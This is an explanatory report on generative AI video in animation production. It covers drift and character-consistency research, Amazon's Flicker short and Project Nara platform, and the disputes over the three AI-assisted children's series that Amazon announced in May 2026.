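Even together, these methods don't stop drift in long videos. *EverAnimate* (2026) starts with a reference image and a complete sequence of poses, but still describes the drift as significant. *Goodbye Drift* (2026) shows two forms of drift in videos that follow depth maps or outlines. The picture changes slowly within each stretch of video, then jumps when the model clears its stored frames and starts the next stretch. Viewers are much more likely to notice the jump than the slow change.

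### Several shots together, with a memory

Since the frames of one clip usually match, researchers have tried generating several shots, including the cuts between them, as a single clip. *EM-Vid* (2026) describes this approach and two alternatives. A system can first make a matching set of still pictures, one or more for each shot, and then animate them. Or it can save pictures from finished shots in a memory and feed them back in when generating later ones.

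Lu and colleagues compared these approaches on 92 stories of six to twelve shots, each lasting a minute at most. Here are some of their results:

| Approach | System | Returning character is the same | Planned camera changes carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every shot separately | Wan2.2 | 23% | 100% |
| Still pictures first | StoryDiffusion | 30% | 83% |
| Several shots together | HoloCine | 52% | 97% |
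| Several shots together | MultiShotMaster | 54% | 99% |
| Memory of earlier frames | StoryMem | 63% | 72% |
| Shots together, with a planned memory | CaT-Movie | 65% | 97% |

Generating shots together more than doubles the score, but the gain comes only from shots that share a run. Within a run, HoloCine and MultiShotMaster kept the character the same in 62% to 83% of checks. Between runs the figure was about 30%, even when the character had been away for only three to ten seconds. The problem is therefore the boundary between runs rather than the length of the absence, and a film has many such boundaries.

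A memory of earlier shots helps keep a character the same in the next one, but it can also carry over details that should change. A saved frame contains the detective's face and also the camera angle, the background and whatever he was holding. StoryMem repeated the old framing at 114 of the 674 places where the story called for a new one. *More Memory, Better Videos?* (2026) found that memory improved a system's recall of characters and objects, but could also bring back characters who had left the story and conditions that no longer applied. For example, the detective might be wearing the coat he took off two scenes ago.

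The memory is also limited by the quality of the pictures in it. According to *GroundShot* (2026), if a character first appears small and blurred in the background, later shots have a poor picture to work from. The paper proposes generating the shots out of story order, so that a good view of the character is available early.

CaT-Movie, Lu and colleagues' system, uses a plan to select what to keep in memory. A language model writes a storyboard that lists the characters, clothes and places in every shot, and ordinary code tracks changes. For each character, the system looks for a clear view from after the latest planned change of clothes or condition. It doesn't automatically use the most recent frame, because errors accumulate when each frame is copied from the one before.

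The researchers tested this choice by removing parts of the system and running it on 30 other stories. The full system kept characters the same in 58% of checks, compared with 49% when it used the latest frames instead and 29% when they retrained it without any reference frames.

The best result in the main comparison is only 65%. If every return of a character had a 65% chance of success, ten returns would all succeed about once in 75 tries, so the 95% in the illustration above is generous. Lu and colleagues tested only openly available models, and built their own on a fairly small model with five billion parameters. Commercial systems may do better. In Huang and colleagues' test, Seedance 2.0 scored well above HoloCine (54.2) and MultiShotMaster (40.5) on faces.

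Characters are harder to keep consistent in longer stories. *EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 140 test episodes of up to 50 shots each and found that consistency fell sharply as the gap between a character's appearances grew. The paper also introduced a system called EntityMem, which makes a separate portrait of every character and checks it before generating any video. An automatic judge accepted EntityMem's returning characters as the same person in 41% of cases, compared with 23% for StoryMem. An image similarity score ranked StoryMem higher, at 0.79 to EntityMem's 0.74, which is another reason to distrust such scores.

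The 41% figure counts a character as a failure if the system drew it wrongly in the first place. In a separate comparison of episodes that both systems completed well enough to score, He and colleagues describe the two as essentially tied on judged identity, so most of the improvement seems to come from drawing the right person at all. EntityMem was also slightly worse than StoryMem at keeping objects the same.

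### Repair by hand

Google's team combined fine-tuning with rough animation to make *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, and had its own researchers on hand to write new tools. Even so, none of the film's final shots came from one click. The artists and researchers reviewed shots in "dailies", regular meetings where a film crew looks at recent work, and sent them back for several rounds of changes.

It is hard to change one thing in a picture without disturbing the rest. Asking a model to fix a mistake sometimes only makes the picture worse, according to *Closing the Loop on Image Generation with MIT CSAIL Professor Frédo Durand* (Woods, 2026). Durand, who works on computer graphics, told Woods that a model should "generate the right picture at the right moment" and that today's tools are "not quite there".

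Google therefore built tools that regenerate only a chosen region. In one shot, the outline of Ada's hair was too thin. A researcher roughly marked where more hair should go, and Veo added a tuft that matched the rest of the picture.

An artist can also paint out mistakes in ordinary effects software, which gives complete control but is slow. A five-second shot has 120 frames, and a correction has to match in all of them or it will flicker. If there are many mistakes, fixing them may take as much time as the model saved.

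### The making of Flicker

This is roughly what happened on *Flicker*, an animated short from September 2026. Amazon has described its struggle with drift in more detail for this film than for any other. Cris Fudge wrote and directed it after his wife told him about an older woman who went from table to table in a library switching on the lamps. FuzzyPixel produced it. The team had earlier made *Picchu*, when it was AWS's internal creative team, and that film took 23 people nine months, according to a session description from the Blender Conference.

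The team started *Flicker* like any other animated film, with a story, concept art, storyboards and draft 3D sets. Working alongside scientists and engineers, the artists made the key art by hand and built 3D models of the characters, props and surroundings. They then fine-tuned AI models on the art and fed in the 3D models to direct the output, combining two of the remedies described above.

Fudge had expected this to produce the images very quickly, but he said "there was always random drift in the AI output". As deadlines approached, the crew spent more and more time fixing the AI's mistakes by hand and less on the story.

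Seungbae Bang, an applied scientist at Amazon MGM Studios, had already moved to another high-priority project but put in extra time to help with *Flicker*. The solution involved the characters' rigs.

A 3D character is a hollow surface, and its rig is the skeleton of joints and controls that moves it. The rig specifies a resting pose and the order in which the joints connect. It often names the joints too, as the rigs in *Joints, Camera, Action! Co-Generating 3D Motion and Video for Arbitrary Rigs* (2026) do. If an animator bends the elbow, the forearm and hand move with it because they come after the elbow in the joint order. A rig state is the full set of control values at one moment, and the same values always put the skeleton in the same pose.

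A generated frame is a grid of coloured pixels with no such controls, so if the woman's arm is slightly too high, the animator has no elbow to adjust. Amazon says Bang's method "created matching representations" between rig states and the AI's output, which let the artists pose the characters more precisely.

Amazon doesn't explain how this worked, and the description fits at least two published methods. One finds the rig settings from the picture. In *Rig Inversion by Training a Differentiable Rig Function*, Marquis Bolduc and Phan (2022) define rig inversion as finding the rig settings that come closest to a given 3D shape. They first train a neural network to imitate the rig, then use it to train a second network that predicts the settings from the shape. *Inverse Rig Optimization from Line Drawings* (2026) does something similar with an artist's line drawings. If Bang did this with generated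 frames, an animator could load the pose into the usual software and correct the arm there.

The other method goes from the rig to the picture, as in *ViPS*, where the poses of a 3D character steer the video model. The artist would pose the arm correctly first, and the model would follow that pose. Bang may have used both methods, since a good match between rig states and pictures would help in either direction.

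A rig would probably not have prevented all of the drift. *Inverse Rig Optimization from Line Drawings* can't handle loose hair or cloth simulated with physics, because their movement depends on what the character did before as well as on the current pose. A method based on rig states could have similar trouble with a swinging coat. A rig also wouldn't necessarily stop a face or a paint texture from changing, and Amazon doesn't specify which kinds of drift the team saw.

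Fudge said the team's final method "significantly reduced" the drift, but Amazon gave no figures for the amount of drift before and after, the number of attempts per shot, or the hours the crew spent on repairs. It also gave no crew size or schedule to compare with those of *Picchu*.

The account of the tools failing is easier to believe than the account of the last-minute success. Amazon sells AI services, so it has little reason to invent a story in which the tools "weren't ready for primetime", and Google's team had much the same problem when it relied on text and fine-tuning. A promotional article does have a reason to end with a success. Even if the method worked as well as Fudge suggests, it needed characters that artists had already modelled and rigged, so a production that copies it has to pay for that work before the AI can save any labour.

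## How does Amazon's production platform work?

Amazon's team had to combine hand-made art, 3D models, fine-tuned AI models and ordinary animation software to make *Flicker*. Project Nara is Amazon's attempt to bring these together in one platform. Amazon was hiring for something like it by about September 2025, when the newsletter article *Amazon’s Next Big Bet* described job advertisements for an unnamed "AI-powered creative suite" that would cover storyboards, character design, animation and adapting films for other countries. Amazon's job advertisement *Lead Support Engineer, AI Studios Engineering* (2026) used the name Nara by March 10, 2026, but Amazon didn't present the platform to the public until May 27.

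The fullest version of the May announcement is in TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*. Nara is a shared online workspace where a team can generate video, edit it, leave comments and follow progress, in both animation and live action. Amazon listed five key features:

- Nara sends each task to the AI model it judges best for the job.
- Its AI agents carry a production's creative context from task to task, and even from one title to another.
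- A link from the camera to the cloud preserves the data that the crew records on set.
- Provenance tracking keeps a record of where each element came from and what people and models did to it.
- "Compounding intelligence" makes every production faster and more efficient than the one before.

Amazon gave no production times to support the last of these claims and didn't explain what accumulates. It might be saved settings, reusable sets and characters, or models that train on finished work, which are very different things for an outside creator.

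### Language models and video models

Nara uses video models from other companies, according to the May announcement. The February Reuters report referred to "large language model providers", and summaries such as Particle.news' *Amazon MGM Studios Sets March Closed Beta for AI Production Tools* repeated the phrase, which could easily lead readers to think that something like a chatbot makes the pictures.

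A language model reads and writes text, so in a system like this it can break a script into a list of shots, find an earlier note from the director, or turn "make him look round a second later" into instructions that a video model accepts. The video model then makes the clip.

An agent is usually a language model connected to other software, so it can have that software produce a shot even if it can't produce one itself. It receives a goal, picks an action such as opening a file or requesting a clip, reads the result, and picks the next action.

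One Amazon job advertisement says that CreativeFlux, the machine-learning layer under Nara, runs image, video and audio models. The March advertisement does mention language models, but for agents that an engineer would build to help users with problems. It is unclear which language models run the production agents.

### The programs that Nara connects to

Nara is supposed to work with the software that artists already know:

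| Program | Main uses in film and television |
| --- | --- |
| Maya | Building 3D characters and sets, rigging and animating them |
| Blender | Much the same work, in a free program; also storyboards |
| Nuke | Layering filmed and generated images into one shot |
| Unreal Engine | Showing 3D scenes instantly, for example on an LED wall |
| Adobe's programs | Editing stills (Photoshop), adding effects and moving graphics (After Effects), cutting footage together (Premiere Pro) |

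The animation studio Laika creates thousands of facial expressions in Maya and then 3D-prints them for its puppets, according to Autodesk's *LAIKA blends digital and physical*. Blender can be useful much earlier in production, for storyboarding. The makers of an Italian animated series drew storyboards on post-its and printer paper before switching to Blender, as they explain in Blender's *Creating “Il Baracchino”*.

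The May announcement mentions the "Adobe Suite" without naming specific programs. An undated Amazon advertisement names After Effects and Adobe Animate, which is for drawn animation, as well as Storyboard Pro, a storyboard program from another company.

A connection can be anything from a button inside Maya to a folder where the artist drops files. The CreativeFlux advertisement mentions integrations where artists interact with the models, which suggests that artists could use a model without leaving the program they are working in.

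### One shot, from storyboard to final edit

Amazon doesn't appear to have published an account of how any shot moves through Nara from start to finish, so this example is imagined. A real actor plays the tired detective in the grey coat. He sits in his third-floor office, turns to the window and sees that the street has flooded. The crew will film the actor and generate the street.

An artist first draws the storyboard. An agent could help by pointing out that the detective has worn his coat since the previous scene and that the shop opposite has a red sign. A language model doesn't retain these details between tasks by itself, so the platform has to store the script, designs, notes and approved shots and give the model the relevant ones for each task. If the platform retrieves an old costume design, the detective may end up in the wrong coat. The same error occurs in memory systems for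 video models.

Next, somebody builds a rough office and street in Maya or Blender and decides where to put the camera. The director can look around the scene in Unreal Engine and move the camera before anyone has built a set. Later, a depth map of the rough street can guide the video model.

On the day of filming, the crew puts a green screen outside the office window. A digital camera can record lens, focus and exposure data along with the picture, and the crew can note the camera's height and position. The effects artists need all this because a street looks different through a wide lens than through a long one. This data can get lost as files pass between departments and companies. Nara's link to the cloud is supposed to keep it with the footage until the end.

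Amazon already had some of the necessary equipment. According to an Amazon advertisement, its "Studio in the Cloud" team runs systems that let productions do editing, colour, effects, sound and final delivery entirely in AWS. But the three series in the May announcement are all animated, so they can't have tested the camera link much.

The artist now asks for a flooded street, seen from above in the rain. To choose a model, Nara needs a description of the task and some record of what each model does well. This shot has no generated face and no cut, so the strengths that distinguish Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 matter little, and the best choice would be whichever model generates water well.

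Amazon hasn't explained how Nara ranks the models, whether price affects the ranking, or whether an artist can overrule the choice. According to the CreativeFlux advertisement, automatic tests should catch any model that has got worse before it reaches artists, and people should check the results where necessary. Human checks are sensible because automatic similarity scores have weaknesses.

Choosing the best model for every task can also make a film less consistent, because two models will draw the same street differently. A LoRA correction fits the model it was trained on, so a production that has trained one model to draw the street may have to repeat the training for another. A team would probably use one model for anything viewers see repeatedly and let Nara select models more freely for the rest.

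The director watches the first versions and comments in the workspace that the water is too clean, so the artist generates more versions. Once the effects supervisor approves one, a compositor uses Nuke to put it behind the actor, matching the colour and grain. An editor then cuts the shot into the scene and perhaps trims half a second from the turn.

Throughout, the provenance record should show that the actor and desk came from the camera and the street from a particular model, as well as who wrote the description, which pictures they supplied and what they changed afterwards. Cheng said that Nara tracks human input so that Amazon can copyright the work and earn money from it, according to *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*. How much legal weight such a record carries is a separate question. The record can also help an artist who needs the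 same street again in three weeks, if it includes the model version, the description and, ideally, the starting noise.

Amazon calls the tracking "complete", but it might miss changes an artist makes on a computer that isn't connected to Nara, such as painting over a frame. Even a perfect record of the production wouldn't include the data an outside company used to train its model.

### Outside models and Amazon's own

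The launch announcement didn't name the outside video models. Kling, which Erwin's team used for the Red Sea, is reportedly one of them. AWS has partnerships with Luma and with fal, a company that gives customers access to many developers' models, but that doesn't prove Nara uses either company's products.

Amazon trained its own models on films and series that Amazon MGM Studios owns. The job advertisement that lists Adobe Animate calls the animation models "Genies" and mentions "copilots", or AI assistants, for live action and visual effects. Another Amazon advertisement refers to "digital second unit" productions. A film's second unit is normally a smaller crew that shoots landscapes, stunts and other material that doesn't need the main actors. A digital one would presumably generate some of those shots.

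These in-house models are supposed to help with character consistency, smooth movement and continuity between shots, which Amazon said no single model could handle. This fits the research on drift, where combinations of methods did better than any one method. That research doesn't show that Amazon's combination works, and the announcement included no scores or failure rates.

Being able to switch models also helps when suppliers retire them. In July 2026, Amazon was winding down most of its general-purpose Nova models, including the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). It is unclear whether Nara ever used either. A production that depended on a single model would have a serious problem if that model were retired mid-season. With several models available, it could switch to another, though it might have to repeat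 its fine-tuning.

### How the description changed by September

Amazon described the platform again in its September 2026 article on *Flicker*, referring to an "AI-Assisted creative suite" and a production service that it "is building". The article didn't use the name Project Nara.

| | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Project Nara | None |
| Status | A platform that selected creators use | A service that Amazon "is building" |
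| Connected programs | Maya, Blender, Nuke, Unreal Engine, Adobe | The same |
| Animation and live action | Both | Both |
| Shared editing, comments and progress tracking | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of model | Nara sends each task to the best model | Creators have all available AI tools in one place |
| Agents that carry context | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Link from camera to cloud | Yes | Not mentioned |
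| Provenance tracking | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Gets faster with each production | Yes | Not mentioned |

The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same platform, because they list the same programs and describe the shared workspace in nearly the same words. Amazon didn't announce in September that it had dropped any features, so the shorter list isn't proof that it did.

The words "is building" are weak evidence of a change. Amazon also says in undated job advertisements that the team is building Nara, sometimes a few lines after describing what the platform does for artists. In June, Masunaga wrote that Nara was "still in beta mode". The May announcement listed features in the present tense, which may have made an unfinished product sound finished.

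The line about choosing models is harder to interpret. In May, the software chose the model. The September wording could mean that artists now choose for themselves, or that the software recommends a model and lets them pick a different one.

### Who may use it, and what AWS gains

In May, only Amazon MGM Studios and the creators it selected for the GenAI Creators' Fund could use Nara. TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders* reports the same restriction. *Amazon's Next Big Bet* had speculated that Amazon might eventually license its software to other studios. The September description doesn't specify who will have access.

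AWS can still make money from a closed platform. Generating video takes a lot of computing, and a production pays for the bad attempts too. The CreativeFlux advertisement describes adding capacity as a production deadline approaches, and reducing the cost of running models by handling several requests together or storing the models' numbers less precisely. When Amazon's own studio pays AWS, however, the money only moves within Amazon.

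The larger benefit is probably advertising. Other studios can't use Nara, but they can rent the same kind of computing from AWS, and Nara gives AWS's sales staff a Hollywood example to show them. AWS did something similar with *Picchu*, which it presented at the Blender Conference as proof that artists in six countries could make a film entirely in the cloud. The fund also lets startups test their products on real productions with help from the studio and AWS, and some of them may become AWS customers.

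Samira Bakhtiar, who runs the AWS business for media, games and sports, said Amazon had built "the only end-to-end AI content creation ecosystem in the industry", by which she meant computing, creative tools, funding and distribution. It is doubtful that Amazon's is the only one, since Google also has a cloud business, its own video model and YouTube.

### What users have described

Nearly everything known about Nara's features comes from Amazon. According to The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform*, Cheng said that one of the biggest complaints from creators is that "AI will not do what you want it to do", and that Amazon was turning models made for social media into usable tools. The complaint is believable because Google's animators and the *Flicker* team had it too, but it is less clear how far Nara has solved the problem.

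Jorge Gutierrez, one of the first three creators, told Cartoon Brew that his series went from first pitch to approval in two months (*Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects*). He was "cautiously optimistic". The two months show how quickly Amazon made a decision, but he didn't describe using the software. He left the programme two days after the announcement.

Next TMT's *Amazon AI chief Albert Cheng to Hollywood* reports that Cheng's introduction of the series gave the impression of a "fine-tuned working model", but doubts his reassurances about jobs. Amazon hosted the conference and was its largest funder, so a keynote there shows how Amazon wants people to see Nara but is a poor source on how often it fails.

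Fudge's account of the drift and repairs on *Flicker* is more informative about the work itself. Amazon says the film "helped define a service", so making it evidently influenced the platform, but Amazon doesn't say that the team used Nara to make it. Fudge and his colleagues also work for Amazon.

Amazon probably has better evidence of its own. In its job advertisements, it asks managers to track how many creators adopt the tools, how much they produce and how reliable the platform is, and one advertisement also lists savings in cost and time. The March advertisement was for a single engineer to handle all support requests from Nara's users, with help from AI agents, which gives a rough idea of the beta's scale at the start.

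## What did the closed beta produce, and how did artists respond?

Closed beta testers used Project Nara to make short animated films, and on May 27, 2026, Amazon announced it had ordered series from the makers of three of the films. Amazon published no measured results. By May 29, the best-known of the three creators had left the programme and apologised, and the artist who invented the main character of another series was calling for a boycott.

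### Who tested the tools

In February, Amazon planned to invite "industry partners" to the beta, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Use AI to Speed Up TV, Film Production* (2026). The company doesn't appear to have published a list of participants. The only testers whose work is publicly known are the makers of the three series: BuzzFeed Studios, the media company pocket.watch, and Jorge R. Gutierrez, the Mexican animator who wrote and directed *The Book of Life*.

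Robert Stromberg, Kunal Nayyar and Colin Brady, who were working with AI Studio in February, aren't among them. They may have tested the tools without getting a series, or they may only have given advice.

Masunaga, who interviewed Cheng for the Los Angeles Times, wrote that the testers had to make an animated short and that Amazon chose the three series "out of those". This suggests there were more than three shorts, but Amazon hasn't said how many. The beta went very well if there were four, but if there were thirty, Amazon didn't want to continue with most of them, possibly because of the stories rather than the software.

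All the known results are children's animation, while the February plan covered film and television in general. Animation is probably an easier test, because generated scenery doesn't have to match footage of real actors.

### Five weeks or eight

The reports disagree about how long the testers had. Masunaga says they had eight weeks to make the short, while The Decoder, citing Variety, reported that each of the three teams had five weeks to make a pilot. The "short" and the "pilot" are probably the same film.

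The beta's March start doesn't settle whether production took five weeks or eight, because it left between eight and twelve weeks before the announcement. Gutierrez's series provides a more helpful limit, since it went from first pitch to approval in two months, or just under nine weeks. Eight weeks of production would have left him less than a week to pitch the idea, learn the software and wait for Amazon's decision, while five would have left him almost four weeks.

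My best guess would be that the eight weeks cover the whole test and the five weeks only the production.

 Amazon hasn't explained the difference, so both figures have to stand.

Either is far less than Gutierrez was used to. He said at the announcement that a pilot normally takes him two years, Malay Mail reported. But that time includes waiting for executives to decide, as well as drawing and animating. Gutierrez had spent years developing projects at most of the older studios, so a quick yes from Amazon would have saved him a lot of time even if he had drawn every frame by hand.

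### No published measurements

Amazon had expected to have results to share by May. It shared three series orders, a list of Nara's features and the first images from the shows. It didn't publish the length or cost of the shorts, the size of the crews, the number of clips the teams threw away or the hours they spent on repairs, and it doesn't seem to have published these figures later in the year.

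The number of weeks is a poor measure of labour without the crew sizes, because a larger crew can do nearly the same amount of work in a fraction of the time. Masunaga suggested to Cheng that some of the production crews he had mentioned had more than 100 people. Cheng may have been talking about other productions, but if one of the shorts had a crew of 100, it would have taken 500 person-weeks (one person's work for one week) over five weeks, or 800 over eight. The 23 people who made *Picchu* in nine months put in about 900, if they all worked on it full time.

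Cheng also told Masunaga that he thought AI could reduce the cost of a show to between half and a fifth of the usual amount. He was describing what he expected for future shows and didn't connect the estimate to anything the testers had done.

The three orders are some evidence that the shorts were at least watchable, since Amazon had seen them finished and presumably wouldn't have decided to spend more money on them otherwise. But Amazon also had its own deadline, which gave it a reason to announce something in May.

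### The GenAI Creators' Fund

Amazon announced the orders at AI on the Lot, an annual industry conference held at Culver Studios near Los Angeles. Cheng opened the conference by calling for tax incentives for "AI assisted" productions. According to *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*, he argued that current incentives favour large productions and should also help small crews, and the audience, mostly AI enthusiasts and people with a stake in the technology, applauded. He also warned that "AI is addictive" and said people should take care not to let their brains "go to waste".

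Amazon MGM Studios and AWS used the same session to announce the GenAI Creators' Fund. TV Technology described three uses for it:

- Professional filmmakers get support to develop ways of working with generative AI.
- Creators with huge audiences on digital platforms, but no access so far to professional tools, get grants for shorts and proofs of concept (small trial versions of a project).
- Startups that build production software get advice from the studio and AWS, who try the software out on real productions.

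Amazon hasn't disclosed the size of the grants. It is also unclear what rights the company gets in return, which a creator would want to know before bringing in a new character.

Cheng told Masunaga that Amazon started the fund to support creators who were willing to try the tools and report back on them, and to show that storytelling matters more than technology. He also hoped that lower costs would let Amazon "hear from a lot more voices". The first recipients aren't great examples of this, since two were media companies and the third was an Emmy winner who had already made series for Nickelodeon and Netflix.

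### Three series for children

| Series | Maker | Story | Where the main character comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Punky Duck* | Jorge R. Gutierrez | A punk duck and his friend Smiley Cat stumble through alien invasions and robot crime in an exaggerated Los Angeles | A new character |
| *Cupcake & Friends* | BuzzFeed Studios | A cupcake and her friends have a sleepover where little goes to plan | BuzzFeed's web series *The Good Advice Cupcake* |
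| *Love, Diana Music Hunters* | Albie Hecht of pocket.watch | A K-pop band flies to Planet Goo to save the aliens with a concert | Diana Kidisyuk, the child star of a YouTube channel |

Cheng's main argument for AI is that cheaper production lets a studio take more creative risks. Of the three shows, only *Punky Duck* was much of a creative risk, since the other two already had a character and an audience. Gutierrez said that taking a chance on an original "feels like a miracle these days". Creative Bloq (2026) suspected that Amazon saw the shows mainly as a demonstration of Nara, and judged that originality hadn't been a high priority.

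Cheng told Variety that all three projects involve human actors and voice talent. On stage, the creators urged other artists to learn the tools. Gutierrez said that "crappy AI slop" would make original work look more original, and he compared the speed of the process to having sex and then being handed the baby. The baby remark spread widely online and reflected badly on him.

### Gutierrez's two days

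Cartoon Brew found it hardly surprising that former studio executives and content farms would take up generative AI, but Gutierrez was known for a handmade look and for speaking up for other artists. He had also criticised generative AI in social media posts in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash*. Tangermann's *Amazon’s AI-Generated Animated Series Canceled After Relentless Derision* described some of these posts as memes. Fans who had agreed with his earlier criticism wanted to know what had changed.

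He first answered that *Punky Duck* was "a big experiment" and that he would be as cautious as possible. He wanted artists to drive the technology, "and not the other way around". This is a serious argument because Amazon was going to build the tools with or without him, and if artists refuse to take part, engineers and executives will decide how the tools work.

His critics thought he would influence Amazon less than Amazon would influence everyone else. A studio that wants to use AI can point to a respected animator who already does, which makes it harder for a junior artist to object. Jamie Lang, the editor of Cartoon Brew, wrote that many saw the partnership as an endorsement of tools that threaten jobs and exploit artists' protected work.

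Some of the disapproval came from people Gutierrez knew. The day after the announcement, Guillermo del Toro, who had produced *The Book of Life*, promoted animated films "made by humans for humans", including the Mexican stop-motion feature *I Am Frankelda*. He did not name Gutierrez, but Kotaku (2026) took the posts as aimed at him, and the timing strongly supports that reading. The voice actor Billy West was blunter, describing generative AI as the work of millions of artists "thrown in a blender" and saying that anyone who uses it becomes "a soul stealer, a grave robber of sorts".

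Steven Spielberg takes a different line. In March, he said that he opposed AI if it replaces a creative individual but saw value in it "in many disciplines", according to Axios. Gutierrez might have said much the same about *Punky Duck*. But in animation the design, the drawing and the movement are all creative work, so it is hard to find a large job for AI that doesn't replace some of that work.

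### Threats and withdrawal

On Thursday, May 28, Gutierrez told his followers that he would leave his comments open so that angry people could "get it all out", but warned that he would report death threats and any threats against his wife and son. Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program* reproduced the post. Someone also edited his Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout". In another post, he wrote that "the racist stuff and the attack on my kid were too much".

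Gutierrez is the main source for the reports of threats against him, and some users accused him of inventing the threats to distract from his choices. Nothing in the reporting supports that accusation. Gizmodo (2026) treated the threats as real, and so did some people who still opposed him. Tangermann quotes a Reddit user who was glad Gutierrez had left the programme but hated that people had threatened him.

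Gutierrez left on Friday, May 29. He wrote that "actions speak louder than words" and that he had meant to show new and experienced artists driving the technology. He apologised to those he had upset and promised to do better.

The animator may have left because critics persuaded him or because the abuse drove him out. Lang noted at the time that the animator hadn't explained his decision, and the animator's own posts support both explanations. He thanked people for information he was still digesting and said he was "absolutely understanding the concern" about AI in animation, but he also said that the attacks had become too much. His departure therefore shows how hard it had become for an admired animator to work with Amazon's tools, but it is weaker evidence that he had changed his mind about them.

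It also left the fund without the only person in the first group who had promised to put artists in charge. His critics didn't consider this a loss because they had never believed one animator could do that from inside Amazon.

### Brantz and the cupcake

Loryn Brantz, an author and illustrator, created the Good Advice Cupcake, or Cuppy, while working at BuzzFeed. She says she based the character on her own personality. On the day of the announcement, she wrote on Instagram that she was "horrified and disgusted" that BuzzFeed had given Cuppy to an AI platform and turned the character into a "soulless AI puppet", as Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans* reported. She asked people to boycott BuzzFeed and all animation made with AI.

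Brantz's complaint is mainly about a broken promise. According to Brantz, BuzzFeed repeatedly assured her that it would never do anything with Cuppy without her input, but gave her no legal way to enforce this and told her she would never need one. She then learned from a leak that talks were under way. She pleaded with Jonah Peretti, then BuzzFeed's chief executive, to stop. He tried to persuade her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and she refused.

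BuzzFeed replied that it would have loved to involve her. It said it had told her that people would do the writing, storytelling and animation, with AI only helping, but that she was "categorically opposed" to AI in all its forms. BuzzFeed said that was her right, but that she couldn't decide what the company does with a character it owns or deny work to others on the project.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. BuzzFeed may well have invited her, and the NDA could have been part of the invitation, since companies often require one before they discuss an unannounced project. Signing it would also have made it risky for her to object in public. BuzzFeed neither confirmed nor denied the promise in its reply to Cartoon Brew. It addressed who owns Cuppy, which Brantz hadn't really disputed.

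Brantz was invited to work on the series and could decline, but had no say in whether it was made. Gutierrez had more power over *Punky Duck*, which lost its creator and director when he walked away.

It is unclear whether anyone trained a model on Brantz's drawings. Keeping the cupcake character consistent between shots would normally require reference pictures or a fine-tuned model, and either would have to be based on some version of her design. BuzzFeed could have had new artists redraw the character first, which might matter legally but probably wouldn't matter to Brantz.

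Another artist had fought BuzzFeed over AI before Brantz did. Kyra Kupetsky, the animator and voice actor who had adapted Cuppy for the web series, also makes *Chikn Nuggit* with the company. A couple of months before Amazon's announcement, she quit over BuzzFeed's plan to use that show to train AI, according to Creative Bloq. "I am very anti-AI and cannot support this," she wrote, as Daily Dot reported. A day later, she said she was having an "open dialogue" with the company, and her departure was brief. Unlike Brantz, who had already left, Kupetsky was still making a series BuzzFeed wanted, so she could withhold her work.

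### The Xerox comparison and entry-level work

In its reply to Brantz, BuzzFeed compared its use of AI to Walt Disney's adoption of Xerox technology, which it said had made "inbetweening" easier. Inbetweening means drawing the frames that connect an animator's main poses. The work is repetitive and traditionally done by beginners.

The comparison is slightly wrong, and the correct version is worse for BuzzFeed. Disney's Xerox process copied finished pencil drawings onto the transparent sheets that the studio photographed. It mostly replaced the inkers, who had done the slow, skilled work of tracing those drawings by hand. Human animators remained central to the films, as BuzzFeed says they will in its series, but the studio needed far fewer inkers.

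Video models can do inbetweening, which means filling in the movement between two fixed poses. If they take over that job, new animators lose paid practice that has helped them learn to do the harder drawings. Supporters answer that the technology could open up the profession, and Gizmodo summarised the hope that AI would give aspiring animators the professional tools and training they now lack. Both could happen, making it easier for a teenager to make a film at home but harder to get a first job at a studio.

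Cheng says total employment will grow because smaller crews will make many more productions. He told Masunaga this before the row over *Punky Duck*, without saying which jobs would be left for beginners.

Artists raised other objections that apply to all generative AI, including its environmental impact and the use of copyrighted pictures to train the models. They also thought the results looked bad. Cartoon Brew counted the images Amazon had picked to publicise the fund among the low-quality examples.

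### Love, Diana and KPop Demon Hunters

The third series, *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, upset people for a different reason. It was accused of copying *KPop Demon Hunters*, a hugely successful Netflix film that had won that year's Oscar for animation. Both are about K-pop musicians, and when Amazon announced its show, fans called it a "mockbuster" (a cheap imitation of a hit) and a "whitewashed bootleg".

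They were judging a title, a picture and a plot summary, because Amazon hadn't released an episode. The title is clearly similar, but the story is less so. Diana's band plays a concert to save aliens, and children's television has had singers who rescue the world before. Neither Hecht nor Amazon seems to have answered the charge.

Producers made mockbusters long before they had AI, so the imitation can't be blamed on the software, but faster production makes the practice more tempting. A conventional animated series can take so long to make that the trend it copies is over before it comes out, while a team that can finish a pilot in five or eight weeks has a good chance of catching the trend.

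Creative Bloq also mentioned an older dispute about Diana, in which some parents objected to her behaviour on the channel and the way it made money from her childhood. She was 12 when Amazon announced the series, and her likeness was already a brand.

### Where the three series stood in late 2026

Amazon didn't comment at first on Gutierrez's exit. A spokesperson later told the Los Angeles Times that the company respected his decision and "his incredible talent", and was still excited about the fund's work. Amazon didn't defend the tools or reply to specific objections, and it gave no sign of slowing down. Other companies were moving the same way, including Netflix, which had recently set up an animation studio built around generative AI and was hiring for it.

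From outside Amazon, *Punky Duck* appears to have ended when Gutierrez left. He said he wouldn't make the series, and no replacement has been announced. News reports called the series cancelled, although Amazon didn't use that word in its statement.

Amazon has not named anyone who left the other two, *Cupcake & Friends* and *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, and its statement implies that work on them continued. Neither had a release date in May, and the last firm news, from early June, was that Amazon still had both in the works. In late October, Barmack (2026), in *Amazon Has TV’s First Fully AI-Made Series. There’s No Going Back*, announced that Prime Video had reached a milestone, but the headline is not enough to show that either had premiered, so their status at the end of 2026 is unclear.

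## How much does AI cut the cost of a film or series?

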